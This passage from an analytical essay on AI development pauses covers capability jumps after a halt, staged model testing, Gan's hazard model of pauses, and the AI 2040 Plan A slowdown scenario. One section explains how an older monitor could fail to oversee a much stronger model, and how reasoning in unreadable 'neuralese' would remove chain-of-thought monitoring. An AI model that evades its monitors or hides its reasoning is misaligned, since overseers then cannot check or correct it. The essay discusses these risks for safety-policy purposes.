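| 970-fold (old research trend, 36 times the compute) | 9.9 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| 9,400-fold (261-fold from algorithms, 36 times the compute) | 13.2 | 6.6 | 5.1 |

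Even a single fourfold step is large by recent standards. It adds about nine ECI points if the slope is 6.5 points, or between five and six if the slope is 4.

Training a separate, finished model at each fourfold step in compute would give better evidence than pausing one big run several times to test it. A paused model usually predicts text worse than a finished model that used the same compute, and it hasn't yet had the post-training that brings out many of its abilities. The smaller runs would add at most a third to the final run's compute, because the largest of them would need a quarter as much, the next a sixteenth, and so on. If the final run took three months, the others would take about a month in total on the same chips. The tests would take much longer than the training, so a company that feared its rivals might skip them.

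### Estimating effective compute before the run

To decide when to run the tests, a developer has to know a training run's effective compute in advance. It can count the operations it plans to use, but it has to estimate how much its algorithms have improved. Normally it can check that estimate against a large run from a few months earlier. After a halt, it could check it only against small experiments and a large run that was years old.

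Suppose the last run before the halt took 100 units of compute, algorithms are now 27 times as efficient, and the developer plans to first test the new model at four times the old model's effective compute. The new run would match the old model after about 4 units and reach the planned test point after about 15. If the developer believed its algorithms were only nine times as efficient, it would schedule the test for 44 units, when the model would already have 12 times the old effective compute.

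An estimate of the capability jump can be too high or too low. Researchers who multiply the gains from separate experiments will probably overestimate the total, since the gains overlap. That error is fairly harmless because it makes the tests come early. Some methods work better in large runs, and a developer that measured them only in small experiments would underestimate the jump and schedule its tests too late.

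The series of smaller models would not fully solve this problem. In the extreme scale-dependent model, quadrupling the compute multiplies effective compute by 16 until compute has caught up with the algorithms. The first few models might look unremarkable, and the later ones would improve much faster than their size suggested. A developer would therefore need to test each finished model before choosing the size of the next one. It would also need to repeat the tests whenever it found a better way to use a finished model, because better tools and longer reasoning improve a model without adding training compute.

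### Overseeing a much stronger model

People can't read everything a model produces, so developers use other models to watch for bad behaviour. Older models are the easiest to trust, because people have used them for longer and they are less able to deceive anyone. But a monitor must also understand what it is watching. Without a halt, a trusted model might be a few points behind the one it monitors. After a halt, it could be 45 points behind and might not be able to follow the code and research plans it has to judge. The new model might also have learned a lot about its monitor, because its training text would include years of public discussion of how the old models behave and how people fool them.

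During a halt, researchers could spend years studying one generation of models, so they would know its weaknesses as monitors unusually well. If the halt still allowed training runs as large as the last frontier run, developers could also train better monitors before it ended. In the middle case, if efficiency gains worked equally well at every size, these would close about half of the capability gap between the monitors and the first models trained after the halt.

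What researchers learn during a halt might not apply to the first models trained after it. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by a co-author of *AI 2040: Plan A*, imagines a long slowdown before the transformer was invented and argues that most of the safety research done during it would have turned out to be useless. It concludes that a slowdown should be judged by how much relevant safety work gets done, not by how long it lasts.

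Most reasoning models now work through problems in words that people and other models can read, and monitoring this reasoning is one current safeguard. During a halt, researchers might discover that models learn more efficiently if they reason in internal numbers that nobody can read, called "neuralese". If a developer used that method in its first training run after the halt, it would lose one of its best ways of monitoring models just as it trained a much stronger one.

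The post's remedy is a "safety tax", in which developers would agree not to use the dangerous method and make up for it with more compute. In the middle case, a company that gave up a method that gave a tenfold efficiency gain would still have a 97-fold jump. Extra chips could therefore make the first model safer as well as stronger, provided that every serious competitor accepted the same restriction.

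### Whether faster progress is more dangerous

We have assumed so far that a jump is more dangerous than the same progress made slowly. But a dangerous model has more chances to do harm the longer it is in use, so passing quickly through the most dangerous capability levels might be safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, includes both effects in a model of a company that divides its growing compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Catastrophe in the economic model means an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

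There are two kinds of hazard, a distinction that Gan takes from Bostrom. State hazard is the monthly danger of having a model of a given capability in the world. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it accumulates with each unit of capability gained. In Gan's notation, slightly simplified,

hazard per month = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

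F is capability, on a scale from 0 (AI that fully automates software engineering) to 1 (AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task). The pace is how much F rises each month, and h and k set the strength of the two hazards at each level. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard.

If a company climbs twice as fast, its monthly step hazard doubles but it climbs for half as many months, so its total step hazard depends only on how far it climbs. Its total state hazard depends on how long it spends at each level, so a slower climb makes it larger. Slowing down therefore makes a catastrophe more likely unless the company uses the extra time to learn something about safety. In Gan's example, a version of the AI Futures Project's compute quotas delays the end of the climb by a year. If safety research achieved nothing, the quotas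 would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

A pause has a more complicated effect, because compute keeps growing and the company can catch up afterwards. In the case where safety research achieves nothing, Gan's catch-up formula is

e^(γ × new date) = e^(γ × old date) + e^(γz) × (e^(γδ) − 1)

The old date is the month in which the company would have reached a given level without the pause, and the new date is the month in which it reaches that level with the pause. The pause starts in month z and lasts δ months, and γ is the growth rate of the company's research capacity, which doubles every year in Gan's scenario. For a 12-month pause at the very start, the last term in the formula is 1, and the company reaches the top level in month 23 instead of month 18. The pause delays it by only about five months because the climb takes 11 months instead of 18. The company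 begins the climb twice as fast as it would have at the same level without the pause, and it is still about a third faster at the end.

The pause changes the total hazard by

hazard while waiting − hazard avoided by spending less time at the later levels

In this example, waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard and catching up removes 0.201. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%, even though nobody learns anything during the pause, because the company waits with a fairly safe model and then moves quickly through the dangerous levels. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk because the model the company waits with is already too dangerous. If every level were equally dangerous, a pause would raise the risk whenever it started.

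The result that catching up reduces risk depends on step hazard rising exactly in proportion to the pace. Gan acknowledges that catching up could add risk if step hazard rose faster than that. If it rose with the square of the pace, for example, a company that climbed twice as fast would accumulate twice the step hazard over the same distance. Missing intermediate models, outgrown tests and weaker monitors are all reasons to expect step hazard to rise faster than the pace, but nobody has measured the relationship.

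Two other simplifications limit the model's usefulness for studying a long halt. In the model, capability rises continuously, so no single training run can skip several levels, as a jump would. Algorithms also don't improve during the pause, so the company restarts with more chips but no better methods. Adding several years of algorithmic progress would make the catch-up faster, which would further reduce the risk under Gan's assumption about step hazard but could greatly increase it under the squared version.

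### Learning before developing

Gan also proposes a policy called "learn-then-replay". The company puts all its compute into safety research for some months, then resumes development along its original path at the original speed, without trying to catch up. After a year, compute has quadrupled, so the capability research that used to need half of it needs only one-eighth. The company can use the rest for safety research or for customers.

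The numbers come from a scenario whose main inputs are judgements.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the climb at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Probability if assessors cap each company's risk | 40% | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Longest acceptable delay | 12 months | Time the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need to catch up |
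| Growth of compute | Doubles every six months | Gan's illustration |
| Effect of research compute | Four times the compute doubles the speed of research | Gan's illustration |
| Division of compute at full speed | 50% capability research, 5% safety research, 45% customers | Gan's illustration |
| Productivity of safety research | A month of work at the usual share removes 8.3% of all later hazard | Fitted to the 40% figure |

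Gan asks whether a regulator could guarantee both that the hazard will never exceed a ceiling and that no level of capability will arrive more than a year late. The ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 57 times the three companies' combined ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. If all compute went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or 17 months in all. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted 12. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both guarantees.

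Learn-then-replay keeps both if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, a year of learning followed by the replay leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%, and at the full assumed productivity it leaves 2%. Customers get no service for 30 months, but they lose only 13% of the total value over five years because most of that value would come towards the end. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was as productive as assumed, the version with the smallest loss to customers would need only 7.5 months of learning. Customers would lose 4.1% of the five-year value, and the risk of catastrophe would be 8%.

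Gan's results are least reliable where they depend on safety knowledge carrying over to stronger models. The basic scenario assumes it carries over completely. If half of it became useless during the climb, learn-then-replay would need safety research to be more productive than Gan assumes. The starting probability of catastrophe matters less. Gan notes that some forecasters put it at 25% and that the medians in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%. Using those figures doesn't change the productivity requirements, because Gan lowers the ceiling in the same proportion.

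Transfer also affects when a company should pause. If knowledge carries over fully, a year-long pause works best at the start. If half of it fades and research on the strongest models is three times as productive, the best time is about nine months in. Pausing then would leave a risk of 27%, only slightly below the 30% from pausing at the start. With only the fading or only the productivity gain, the difference would be negligible.

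### Lifting the limit in steps

A planned end to a halt could work like the series of smaller models, with the authorities raising the limit one step at a time and testing in between. But chips and algorithms would keep improving meanwhile. If efficiency tripled and the chip stock grew 3.3-fold each year, the effective compute available to developers would grow about tenfold a year. Authorities that raised the limit fourfold every seven months would barely keep up, and the overhang would never shrink. With a fourfold step every six months, a 970-fold overhang would take about 14 years to use up. With a step every three months, it would take about two years, but testers would have only three months for each model. A schedule slow enough for careful testing therefore also needs some restraint on research or chipmaking.

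*AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes in detail how a slow, staged rise in capability might work. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree on a slowdown that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen, a member of the group, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

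*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by a contributor to the scenario, describes its main steps. The two governments find an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect. They set a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. Companies still train and sell models under the ceiling. The governments stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when models reach roughly the level of the best human experts. They then use large numbers of these models, closely guarded, to work on alignment.

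Going more slowly would be risky because agreements tend to fall apart. Astral Codex Ten notes that the American and Russian treaties limiting nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A hidden project using the missing 1.5% of chips might also build dangerous AI after a decade or more, and better technology would eventually let people train such systems on ordinary equipment.

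Unlike the kind of halt described so far, Plan A slows algorithmic progress and lets compute grow. It argues that algorithms, being information, will leak to hidden projects, while inspectors can watch data centres. More compute also lets companies absorb the "safety tax", the extra resources needed to make AI safe. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement would instead tightly limit the supply of chips, which would also slow algorithms, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

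Raising a ceiling in steps also requires someone to decide when each step is safe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a forum post, objects that the plan covers in detail how to monitor compute and each side's power to destroy the other's compute, but includes no decision procedures. If American and Chinese experts disagree about whether a model has passed its tests, the ceiling stays where it is, and the pressure to abandon the agreement grows as unused chips accumulate.

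### When an agreement collapses

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports a co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down, or getting significantly worse, within ten years. If the risk were constant, that would be about 7% a year, or roughly a one-in-five chance over a three-year halt. The post gives a 20% probability to a hidden project overtaking the official ones, but considers a collapse the greater danger overall.

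A collapse of the agreement would remove the intermediate steps, and Plan A leaves a very large amount of compute unused. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, total compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make a runaway improvement of AI by AI about five times as fast. By that estimate, the runaway improvement would go 25 times as fast as it would have without any agreement if the agreement failed in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it failed in 2040. A process that would have taken a year could take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second.

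These figures are probably too extreme. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* replied that compute isn't the only input, and that some steps take time however many chips a company has. If such steps made up even a tenth of a year's work, that work would take at least five weeks, which would still leave little time for testing.

Algorithms would add to the problem. Under Plan A, companies must publish their research, and an international body decides which methods are too dangerous to use. Forethought points out that a country breaking the agreement could adopt all the banned methods almost at once. The same would be true of a simpler halt with open research, because every developer would already know how to build the model the rules had prevented.

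Under the plan, the extra compute would be destroyed if the agreement failed. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, within easy reach of the other side. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each rival would also control switches that could disable the other's chips. In a breakdown, each country would destroy its own data centres before leaving them, then fall back on a "cold storage" reserve, a smaller stock of chips split in roughly the same proportions as before the agreement.

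Forethought doubts that this would work for three reasons:

- Inspectors might need days to detect a violation, and by then the country that broke the agreement might have its superintelligence or have copied its models elsewhere.
- Troops might defend the data centres, or engineers might secretly have disabled the switches.
- A government might choose not to act. If China discovered that the United States was cheating, destroying American data centres would mean losing its own, along with the factories and robots that by then made up much of its economy.

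Forethought considers the last problem the most serious. The fear of retaliation that is supposed to deter a nuclear attack would here discourage a country from enforcing the agreement. One fix Forethought suggests is to let highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres automatically, but this would require trusting AI with the kind of decision that the slowdown is meant to keep in human hands.

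Forethought leans towards a different order, in which governments first ban new chip factories and data centres and let capability rise slowly through better algorithms. If that proved too dangerous, they could add compute later. The reverse would be much harder, since it would mean destroying data centres people had come to depend on. But algorithms leak more easily than chips, and developers would have less spare compute for safer methods. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer overall.
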